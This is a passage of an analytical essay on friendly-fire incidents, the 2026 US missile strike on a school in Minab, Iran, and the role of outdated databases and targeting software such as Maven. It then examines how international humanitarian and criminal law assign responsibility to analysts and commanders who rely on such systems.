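American forces still shoot down friendly aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down an F-16 on 4 December 2026. The pilot ejected safely. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18. Toropin does not say whether automation contributed to either mistake.

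### What a second look requires

The crew of the Vincennes needed to rely more on their system's data, while the Patriot crews needed to rely less on their system's classifications. No single instruction about how much to trust the system would have suited both.

Scepticism would have carried risks even in Iraq, because a Patriot crew with no second source of information could not tell the two false targets from the nine real ones. If such crews had refused to fire at any of the 11, they would have spared both aircraft but let through nine ballistic missiles, at a time when commanders feared chemical warheads. A working identification system or a link to another radar would have given them grounds to refuse some shots and not others.

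The crew of the Vincennes had the evidence available but did not use it well. Several of them agreed that the aircraft was descending, which may have made the report more convincing, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that view independently. If three people repeat what a fourth has said, the captain still has only one observation, so checking the altitude on a console once would have been more useful than hearing all of their reports.

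Experience does not ensure that an officer will check the information himself. Fogarty's report shows that the anti-air warfare officer was among the most experienced people in the room, with five years on the ship. He was also responsible for the other ships' air defence and for reporting to headquarters by radio on both the gunboat battle and the air situation. Fogarty thought these duties had made it harder for the officer to assess the aircraft himself, and recommended that whoever held the post should no longer have to handle the radio.

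## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building was listed as part of an Iranian military base. American targeting staff had years to notice that it was a school, while the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had only minutes or seconds to notice their mistakes.

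The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Much of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN, Bloomberg and other news organisations. Some of their reporting is available only in other outlets' summaries.

### The attack and the dead

The war had just begun, and the school was closing early. Teachers were calling parents to come and collect their children, and many parents later said they had half an hour or less between the first call and the strike. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. The provincial governor put the attack earlier, at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved a group of pupils to the prayer room, which the second missile hit.

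Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. The local prosecutor's final count, announced in April, was 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Higher totals from the first weeks still circulate. Iranian authorities had earlier reported 168 deaths, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. The lower totals have better support, because Airwars found independent sources for nearly all the people on the prosecutor's list. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school.

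President Donald Trump said on 7 March that the attack was "done by Iran". The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. ProPublica points out that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Within days, officials told reporters that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. By June the government had not formally admitted harming civilians, though it had said the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base.

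### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, in the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026, as summarised by Erfan (2026) in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

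The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, still listed the school in its database as part of the Guard compound. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) recounts a preliminary finding, obtained by The New York Times, that Central Command fired on coordinates from that database.

Bloomberg reported that an analyst spotted the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that investigators found a missed note and systems that did not exchange data. A source told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but that the findings never reached the database. The source may have been describing the same episode.

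The analyst's note was the earliest known chance to prevent the strike, but no link between the two systems carried the correction to the main database, and apparently nobody entered it there by hand. It is not clear why the analyst did not correct the main database directly. The analyst may have lacked the authority to edit it or assumed that somebody else would.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because software could have compared satellite images or searched the internet. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But the analyst had detected the change seven years before the strike, so better detection software feeding the same unconnected system would only have produced another note that the targeting staff never saw.

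*Release the Minab Report*, an opinion piece in Truthdig, says the strike left untouched a clinic that had opened in the complex barely a year earlier. It argues that either the targeting was precise enough to spare the new clinic but still hit the older school through carelessness, or the attack on the school was deliberate. The first could have happened because staff may have recorded the clinic correctly when it opened without rechecking an entry already in the database. It is also uncertain that the clinic escaped, because the prosecutor's list of the dead includes a technician from a clinic next to the school.

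The same piece cites evidence of a "double tap", a second strike aimed at survivors or rescuers. The two missiles hit less than a minute apart, and could equally have been launched together at a single target. The interval was too short for anyone to assess the first hit and call off the second missile.

### The checks before launch

Staff had another chance to check the intelligence as they prepared targets for the campaign. The Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts that prompted users to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior officials ignored repeated warnings of this kind for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike.

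Analysts could not update every entry in the database before the war began, but that does not explain why commanders attacked sites that were still in the backlog. Commanders needed recent images only of the places they intended to hit in the first days, and they could have held back any site that nobody had rechecked. Delay can let a mobile launcher escape, but it would have mattered little against a base that had been in the same place for over a decade.

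An old entry is not necessarily wrong, but by bypassing the warnings, officials in effect left it to anyone who doubted the target to prove the entry wrong. The published accounts do not identify the officials or make clear whether the decision covered every old entry, and it is not known whether anyone objected.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm might also have caught the error. According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg investigation, Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered cuts that reduced their number by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 across the department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A PBS report carried by WHYY gives a smaller cut at Central Command, two-thirds, which would have left three or four of the ten people.

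At ten minutes each, checking the opening day's roughly 1,000 targets would have taken one person about 167 hours, or ten people about 17 hours each. The cuts therefore reduced what the team could have checked, although even the full team might have skipped a site listed in the database as purely military.

Lawyers were another possible safeguard. Former military officials told Albergotti that the compound was probably a deliberate target from a list that Central Command had built up over decades and that military lawyers scrutinised. They said that staff would have removed the target if anyone had identified it as a school. But if the target folder describes a military compound, a lawyer will assess the legality of attacking a military compound, and an estimate of civilian harm will leave out the pupils. If these reviewers all relied on the DIA's entry, each could have worked conscientiously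 and still approved the strike. Outside vetting was also unlikely if the commander followed American doctrine and reserved it for targets that seemed easy to mistake.

Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. The procedure depends on a reviewer becoming suspicious, and a reviewer who has only an old image has little reason to. Running the comparison automatically on every old entry would have removed the need for suspicion.

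Bloomberg reported that the order for an extensive assault came in the final days of February and left staff with far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Officials involved in the internal review reportedly described this lack of time, which is better evidence of haste than the number of strikes.

The people who launched the missiles probably had the least opportunity to stop the attack. Launch crews fire Tomahawks at coordinates they are given, often from hundreds of miles away, so they cannot see the target. Controllers can redirect recent versions of the missile in flight, but they would have needed a reason to. It is not publicly known whether anyone was watching the school as the missiles approached.

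### Maven's part in the strike

Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran, according to a Reuters report cited in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), so staff probably used it for the strike on the school. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven combined data, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated plans of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. These reports don't establish that Maven proposed the school as a target.

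The main evidence against Maven comes from Bloomberg's investigation, which cites officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. The officials said investigators blamed over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. Staff used Maven to build and vet lists of proposed targets in minutes, work that had previously taken hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected the system to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

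Headlines about this finding overstated it. In Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, and in the headline of a French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, investigators call Palantir's AI the origin of the strike. In the text of both articles, AI is only one of several contributing causes.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the staff made an error of omission, failing to look for a problem because Maven had not reported one. The students in Skitka's experiment often made the same error, but they had the gauges in front of them, whereas staff at Central Command would have had to find a recent image.

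Maven may never have had the function the staff were counting on. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature to "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that had contributed to the deaths. The new feature suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't show that Palantir had promised one before the strike. It would help to know what Palantir or the Pentagon had told the staff that Maven could detect.

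CNN's reporting complicates the account that staff relied too much on Maven. The New Arab does not name the platform that issued the re-verification warnings. If it was Maven, the software warned about old intelligence and people ignored it, which is close to the opposite of relying on it too much. If it was another program, staff may have dismissed its warnings while being reassured that Maven had issued none. The two accounts would also be consistent if the warnings concerned the age of entries in general and staff had expected Maven to find the specific inconsistencies in the Minab file.

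Reports also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven. The Decoder refers to earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Anthropic has an interest in the narrower description. The available reports do not connect Claude to the Minab target. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had any role in the strike.

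Others blame people. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The other killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after a misidentification in 2021. Project Maven did not exist in 2015, which shows that American forces can make catastrophic targeting errors without it.

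Albergotti's sources are probably right that the Minab error entered the targeting process years before anyone planned the opening day of this war, through a database that people had failed to update. But his article appeared in March, before the CNN and Bloomberg investigations, and his sources mostly described how targeting normally works. They could not explain why nobody caught the error in February.

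Outdated data and over-reliance on Maven can both explain the strike. An accurate database would have prevented it even if staff relied heavily on Maven, and so would checking a recent image, even with the old entry still in the database. The evidence for outdated data is much stronger because it includes satellite images with known dates as well as accounts from several groups of officials. The evidence for over-reliance comes mainly from people describing a review that nobody outside the government can read, and some of them may prefer to blame a program rather than a colleague.

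Maven may also have contributed indirectly by shortening the work on each target, which allowed commanders to plan a larger first day than their staff could otherwise have prepared. The commanders could instead have used the time saved to recheck old entries, and they made the decision not to, regardless of what the software displayed.

### The investigation and its consequences

The military seems to have understood the mistake quickly. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how it had happened, and added, "It was obviously old info." A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately of a hit on the school site, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

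The formal investigation opened in March. Michigan Public (2026) reported that investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from the planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command took charge, and Central Command received the findings in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, another summary of CNN's reporting. An official blamed the further delay on the need to trace layers of mistakes that went back years. In May, Admiral Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end".

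As of early July, Central Command had not ordered the usual intelligence review, an omission CNN's sources called unprecedented after such a prominent strike. Analysts had completed the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week of the strike, but those stages cover only basic questions. The review is the next stage, in which DIA analysts would normally go through all the available intelligence to work out what had happened.

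One source said that this review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another gave a political reason. After American strikes on Iran in June 2025, a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the country's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. Central Command also restricted access to the interviews from the Minab investigation to a few officers while commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. If other entries in the database were as old as the one for Minab, those commanders may have kept using them without learning what had gone wrong.

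In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report to be published before the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have released it, and no disciplinary action against anyone involved had become public, though a private reprimand could have gone unnoticed.

Members of Congress have pressed for answers since March. More than 45 senators asked Hegseth whether the United States was responsible and what earlier analysis of the building existed, according to the Daily Herald. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked about AI's role in choosing targets. In July, lawmakers again demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A bipartisan group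 of senators has since tried to freeze 75% of Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over this and other civilian-harm investigations. In September, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth, noting that the strike came after he had moved to repeal the military's requirements for protecting civilians.

The published accounts name only Hegseth in connection with a decision that may have weakened the checks. They do not name the officials who bypassed the warnings or the people who left the 2019 note in an unconnected system. Until the Pentagon identifies them, at least by position, outsiders cannot tell whether the officials who bypassed the warnings also set the deadline that made rechecking difficult or were trying to meet one set by someone else.

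Foreign and international bodies have gone further than the American government. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, and judged that leaving the database out of date was worse than negligent. The State Department rejected the mission's findings as lacking credibility. On 22 November *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported that the Iranian government had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries.

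## The legal responsibility of operators and commanders

An armed force can break the law of war through carelessness, but a person is usually guilty of a war crime only if they acted intentionally. People arguing about the Minab strike often confuse the two. Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, therefore considers separately whether the attack broke the law of war, whether it was a war crime, and whether any individual is criminally responsible. It concludes that the military failed in its duty to verify the target, but that the evidence then available did not point to a war crime.

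### Duties before and during an attack

The main treaty on these duties is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from attacking if the expected civilian losses would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If in doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian under Article 50 and presume under Article 52 that a house, school or place of worship has no military use.

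This presumption puts the burden of proof on the attacker. An instruction to accept the software's output unless someone can show that it is wrong puts the burden on whoever questions the output. A commander might reply that the presumption applies only in cases of doubt and that his analysts had none. But analysts ordered not to check the output will seldom doubt it, and the duty to verify exists partly to stop attackers from avoiding doubt in this way.

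Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions does not specify how much doubt there must be before a person is presumed to be a civilian. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. Lawyers have not agreed on a percentage, so it is unclear whether a one-in-ten chance that a man is a civilian would count as substantial doubt.

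Article 57 does not specify who must cancel an attack, so the duty can extend to a pilot or an analyst as well as a commander. Britain declared that the duty applies only to people with the authority and practical ability to cancel the attack. This reading avoids demanding the impossible, but it also means that a commander can remove an analyst's legal duty to stop a strike by removing the analyst's authority to do so.

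In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) argues that the duty to verify begins long before an analyst opens a file. Staff first decide which groups they may lawfully attack, choose a method for classifying people, and select the features that will mark someone as a member. They then apply those features and locate the person. Wolf thinks the duty covers all of these stages, since an error at any of them can kill a civilian. He imagines staff who carefully establish that a factory is a military target but then order pilots to fly too high to tell it from a civilian factory nearby.

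On this view, deciding to treat frequent changes of phone as a sign of militancy is a legal decision as well as an engineering one. Wolf's first proposed precaution is to measure how often the chosen features mark civilians as targets. Without that figure, a commander cannot judge how many lives a further check would save.

### Which states these rules bind

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Britain and Australia, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Many of its rules still bind states outside the protocol through customary law, which grows out of the practice of states and does not depend on a treaty. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably customary, and Just Security treats it as binding on the United States.

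American military lawyers, however, long rejected the presumption of civilian status. From its first publication in 2015, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contained no such presumption. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the first in a series of commentaries from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, reports that leading experts called this a "clear error". Another commentary in the series quotes the Pentagon's reasoning that enemy fighters might exploit a presumption by mixing with civilians and so put more civilians in danger.

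In July 2023 the Pentagon changed its Law of War Manual, which now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information "indicates" that they are military objectives. This may still be weaker than the rule in Additional Protocol I, which keeps the protection in place when there is doubt. Under the manual, information that points to a military objective can remove the protection. A database entry that lists a school as part of a naval base is such information, even if it is ten years old.

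A further Lieber Institute commentary explains that, under the manual, decisions about targets must also be consistent with the duty to take feasible precautions to verify them, so an officer who never checked the age of the entry could still be in breach. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, Voss (2023) considers the revisions significant but confusing to put into practice. The U.S. Department of Defense stressed that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

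The International Criminal Court can try individuals under a different treaty, the Rome Statute, which established the court. The United States and Israel are not members. The court can still try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory, and it claims jurisdiction over Gaza on that basis. Under Article 17, it must leave a case to national authorities if they are genuinely investigating or prosecuting it.

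### Deadlines that attackers set for themselves

A precaution is feasible if it is practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf therefore accepts that an attacker may weigh the military disadvantage of a check against the lives it would save. He counts it as a disadvantage that the same staff will process fewer targets if each review takes longer.

He compares a system that is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 with one that is wrong in one case out of 100. Halving the errors would prevent 100 mistaken identifications per 1,000 in the first system but only five in the second. The same delay might therefore be legally necessary with the first system and optional with the second.

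The military disadvantage of a delay also depends on the target, since a mobile launcher may escape but a fixed headquarters will not. If a delay only reduces the number of targets per day, a commander can often prevent the reduction by assigning more reviewers.

Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, add that technology can raise the legal standard, because an advanced military may have to take extra precautions that software makes possible. A force that saves an hour of data gathering on each target will find it harder to argue that it could not spare five minutes to look at a recent image. Shoker and Dorsey also question whether an attacker that chooses to speed up its operations before it properly understands the civilian surroundings can still claim to have taken the precautions the law requires.

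The law judges people by the circumstances they faced, so an analyst given 20 seconds has a good defence for not doing 20 minutes of work. But Article 57 also applies to the people who planned the attack, who may have set the deadline. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets.

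No court appears to have ruled on a deadline that a military force sets itself for checking software's recommendations. If such a deadline could define what was feasible, the force could reduce its duty to almost nothing by shortening the deadline. It makes more sense to judge the analyst by what was possible within the deadline, and the commander by the reasons for imposing it.

### What an operator must have known

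The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to direct attacks intentionally against civilians. Under Article 30, a person must generally act with intent and knowledge to be guilty. Someone intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a factual mistake, even an unreasonable one, is a defence if the person therefore lacked the required intent or knowledge.

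The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller gives the example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle because he believes it is an enemy tank. Even if the vehicle turns out to be civilian, the soldier has not committed a war crime. An analyst who believes what the software shows is in the same position, even if he was careless to believe it.

Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, attacking civilians is a grave breach, and therefore a war crime, if the attack is "wilful" and causes death or serious injury. In its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence. Attackers are reckless if they see a serious risk that the victim is a civilian and attack anyway, and negligent if they fail to see a risk they should have seen.

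Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that judges at the International Criminal Court interpreted their statute narrowly in 2008. They read the crime of attacking civilians as chiefly requiring direct intent, meaning that the attacker set out to attack civilians. Bo expects the law to move towards tests based on knowledge and risk, because people who supervise software will mostly cause harm by failing to intervene. This is a forecast, since nobody had yet stood trial for a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting when she wrote.

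The argument for including recklessness is that someone who does not care whether he is killing a civilian is hardly better than someone who means to. If only direct intent counts, the accused also gains a legal advantage from being indifferent. The argument against is that soldiers routinely take risks with incomplete information, and a court could easily mistake a hard decision for a reckless one. Article 22 of the Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

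The choice of legal standard may explain part of the disagreement over Minab. Just Security saw no war crime because nobody seemed to have known that the building was a school. The United Nations mission thought that the failure went beyond negligence, which could matter if the standard is recklessness but not if it is direct intent. Just Security also wrote before reports emerged that officials had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Those reports, if correct, bring the case closer to recklessness, although a warning that intelligence is old does not show that the building is a school.

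Deliberate ignorance is harder to classify. An analyst might suspect that a target is a civilian and leave the file closed to avoid finding out. Courts in many countries treat this as equivalent to knowledge, but Article 30 defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists, and suspicion is not quite awareness. The rule about people who "consciously disregarded information" is in the provision on civilian superiors, not in Article 30. A court might still infer from the analyst's efforts to avoid the file that he already knew its contents.

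An order not to question the system's outputs makes deliberate ignorance difficult to prove. The analyst can say that he left the file closed because he was following orders, and this will usually be true. He may know that the system is wrong one time in ten without suspecting that it is wrong about the man on his screen. The table sets out how the main standards would probably apply to him if the target was a civilian.

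| What the analyst believed | Rome Statute | Standard including recklessness | US dereliction of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target was a militant | No crime | No crime | Only if he had a duty to check |
| There was a serious risk of error | Probably no crime | Possibly a crime | Likely if he had a duty to act on doubts |
| The target was probably a civilian, so he avoided looking | Disputed | Probably a crime | Likely if he had a duty to check |
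| The target was a civilian | Crime | Crime | Yes, among graver charges |

The last column refers to Article 92 of the American military's criminal code, which Just Security considers the most realistic basis for prosecuting anyone over Minab. Prosecutors need to show only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. But an order to accept the software's output may remove the analyst's duty, in which case the charge would fit the officer who issued the order better than the analyst.

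In Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), Khyati Singh warns that the law holds operators responsible for recommendations they had no time or information to contest. This is mostly wrong about criminal law, because an operator who lacked that information usually also lacked the required intent. Her warning is more persuasive about blame in general. Bo cites research on aviation, where pilots continued to take the blame for accidents after automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

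### Superior orders and refusal

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order excuses a subordinate only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. An instruction to treat the software's identifications as correct could meet all three conditions, because it resembles an office procedure and does not name a victim.

The defence of superior orders would make little difference to most analysts. An analyst who honestly believes that the target is a militant has not committed a war crime, so he needs no defence. If he knows that the target is a civilian, the order is manifestly unlawful and the defence fails. The defence would matter more if courts accepted recklessness as grounds for guilt, because an analyst could then be guilty while unsure whether the target was a civilian.

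Pressure from superiors is a defence only if it amounts to duress, which Article 31 of the Rome Statute limits to threats of imminent death or serious bodily harm. A reprimand, a poor performance report or a superior's anger would not qualify.

A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. In 1958 an Israeli military court, trying border police for a massacre at Kafr Qasim, compared the illegality of such an order to a black flag flying above it. A soldier who refuses an order that is less obviously unlawful takes a personal risk. Under the American *Manual for Courts-Martial*, a subordinate disobeys an order at his peril unless it is patently illegal.

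An analyst would find it hard to justify refusing the whole procedure. He might be right that an order to skip checks breaches Article 57, but he would have to show that the checks were feasible, and the evidence for that is probably classified. Refusing a single target is easier to defend. If he has evidence that the target is a civilian, a general instruction to trust the software does not authorise the attack. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum, reminds officers that they can say no.

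An analyst's refusal may not stop the strike, since a superior can overrule it. But if the analyst records the reasons for refusing, the superior can no longer claim to have been unaware of the evidence, which may affect the superior's own liability.

### How a commander can be liable

Commanders can be liable for crimes they order or fail to prevent. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers anyone who orders a war crime or commits one "through another person", even if that person is not criminally responsible. An analyst's good-faith approval therefore does not excuse a commander who knowingly has a civilian's name put on a target list.

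But the commander must also have had the required intent and knowledge. An order to stop checking names is not an order to kill civilians, even if civilians die as a result. Prosecutors would have to show that he meant civilians to be attacked or, on a broader reading, knew that they would be.

Command responsibility under Article 28 concerns failures to act. It applies when forces under a commander's effective control commit crimes because he did not control them properly. It also requires that he knew or, in the circumstances, "should have known" about the crimes, and that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them, stop them or refer them for investigation.

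Just Security doubts that this rule would cover Minab, arguing that a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. But that is the test for civilian superiors. A military commander can be guilty if he merely should have known, which is easier for prosecutors to prove. A defence minister would normally be judged by the civilian test, unless the judges decided that he was in effect acting as a military commander.

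Even the easier test requires a crime by a subordinate, and there is often none when the mistake comes from software. An analyst who honestly believes a wrong recommendation has not committed a war crime. His commander may have known that staff were rushed, badly trained and forbidden to check recommendations, but there was no crime for him to prevent. The software's error is not a crime either, because the law does not treat software as a person, although some scholars have proposed treating such systems as "digital subordinates".

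Perversely, the less a commander lets his analysts learn about errors, the less likely they are to commit crimes for which he could be held responsible. If he lets them open the files, and one recognises a civilian but approves the strike anyway, his own legal risk increases.

Additional Protocol I partly solves this problem. Article 86 deals with superiors who fail to prevent a "breach" by a subordinate, and a breach need not be a crime. If an analyst fails to verify a target when he could have, a superior who had information about this practice and let it continue may face disciplinary or criminal action under national law. Article 87 requires states to make their commanders prevent and report breaches.

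West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that the existing rules on commanders and states are sufficient, and that armed forces should concentrate on predictable systems, training and discipline. She has a good case for states, because Article 91 of the protocol makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable to pay compensation for violations. Her argument is less convincing for individual criminal liability, because a state can owe compensation for a strike even when no court could punish anyone for it.

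### Whether knowing an error rate is knowing of a crime

The Israeli officers who described Lavender said the army knew that about 10% of the names were wrong. If the errors are independent, a commander who approves 50 names from such a list has a 99.5% chance of approving at least one wrong name. The International Criminal Court's appeal judges have interpreted the "ordinary course of events" in Article 30 of the Rome Statute as virtual certainty. The commander may therefore seem to know that he is attacking civilians.

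A known error rate probably does not prove the crime of attacking civilians, at least under a standard of direct intent. The crime requires directing an attack at civilians, and a commander who knows that some targets will be wrong still directs each strike at a supposed militant. The law does not require armies to be infallible, and if knowing the error rate were enough for guilt, almost all commanders in a long war would be criminals. Even if only 1% of targets were wrong, a commander who struck 1,000 of them could expect about ten mistakes and would be almost certain to make at least one.

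The law prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a method that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Wolf thinks this ban might cover a system with an extremely high rate of false identifications if human reviewers did not correct them. States have not agreed on a threshold, and Bo asks whether it should be 50% or 70% but does not answer. A system whose identifications are correct 90% of the time would probably be lawful under this rule.

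A system's known error rate can be strong evidence that a commander failed to take precautions. Suppose a commander knows that 10% of the names on a target list are wrong and that a short check would remove half of these errors. He then knows roughly how many people the check would save. If he refuses it without a military reason, he has probably breached Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, and where recklessness is enough for criminal liability, prosecutors would have the start of a case against him.

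More detailed figures would make his position worse. An audit might reveal that half the names taken from a civil defence roster were wrong. If he left all those names on the list, he would be ignoring a much higher risk to people he could identify.

The error rate also affects the test of excessive harm. Suppose a force bombs 100 homes, and each strike is expected to kill the target and four civilian bystanders. If every target is a militant, the expected toll is four civilians for each militant. If 10 of the targets are civilians, the toll is 410 civilians and 90 militants, or about 4.6 civilians for each militant. At an error rate of 30%, the ratio is about 6.1.

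Lawyers usually treat whether a target was correctly identified and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive as separate questions. But a commander who knows how often targets are misidentified and leaves this out of his estimate is understating the harm he expects. This could matter in a prosecution, because Article 85 of Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian losses.

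### One strike in two roles

An article in The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike. An ally's software has recommended the target with a confidence of 0.94, based on 16 hours of observation by intelligence staff he has never met. His legal officer has 30 seconds to advise him. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. The strike in the article goes well, but published Australian doctrine does not yet specify which standard applies.

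Suppose instead that the strike kills a teacher. The raw file showed that his phone was at a school every weekday, but an analyst passed the recommendation on under a standing order not to recheck anyone who scored above 0.9. The teacher was asleep at home and would have been there for hours, so there was time to check the file.

If the analyst never opened the file, he has almost certainly not committed a war crime. It would also be difficult to charge him with neglecting his duty, because the order had relieved him of the duty to look. If he opened the file, noticed the school and thought there was a serious chance of a mistake, he should at least have reported his concern. He would probably not be convicted under the Rome Statute, but he might be under a standard that includes recklessness. If he recognised the man as a teacher with no connection to the fighting and passed the name on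 anyway, he helped to kill someone he knew was a civilian, and the standing order would not excuse him.

If the commander wrote the standing order himself, he breached Article 57 by ruling out a check of each raw file, which was feasible unless most of the targets were about to disappear. He knew from an audit that 6% of the people who scored above 0.9 were wrongly identified, so he could expect 30 errors in 500 strikes. Spending five minutes on each file would catch 20 of them and take about 42 hours of staff time in total, or roughly two hours for each mistaken strike prevented. His 90-second limit does not excuse him, because a sleeping target did not require such a quick decision.

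The commander did not order an attack on someone he knew to be a civilian, so he would probably escape conviction for a war crime under the Rome Statute. Command responsibility becomes possible only if the analyst understood that the man was a civilian. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander should have known that his staff were passing on the names of civilians. If the analyst worked for the ally, they would also have to show that the commander had effective control over the analyst, which is unlikely.

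The result would have been different if the man had been about to leave for a rocket launcher. Five minutes might then have been too long, and an honest mistake could have been lawful. The result would also have been different if the analyst had telephoned the commander about the school and the commander had told him to carry on. The commander would then have had specific information about this man, and his duty to stop the attack would have been much harder to deny.

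### Kunduz and Kabul

American investigations of mistaken strikes have rarely led to criminal charges. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew believed they were firing at a building the Taliban had seized.

The military's inquiry found that some of those involved had broken both the rules of engagement and the law of war. It did not find a war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, faced administrative or disciplinary measures ranging from retraining and counselling to reprimands and removal from command, but no one faced criminal charges.

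In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a car through Kabul for about eight hours because the crew believed its driver was preparing a bombing. The driver was an aid worker, and the drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law. In December the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

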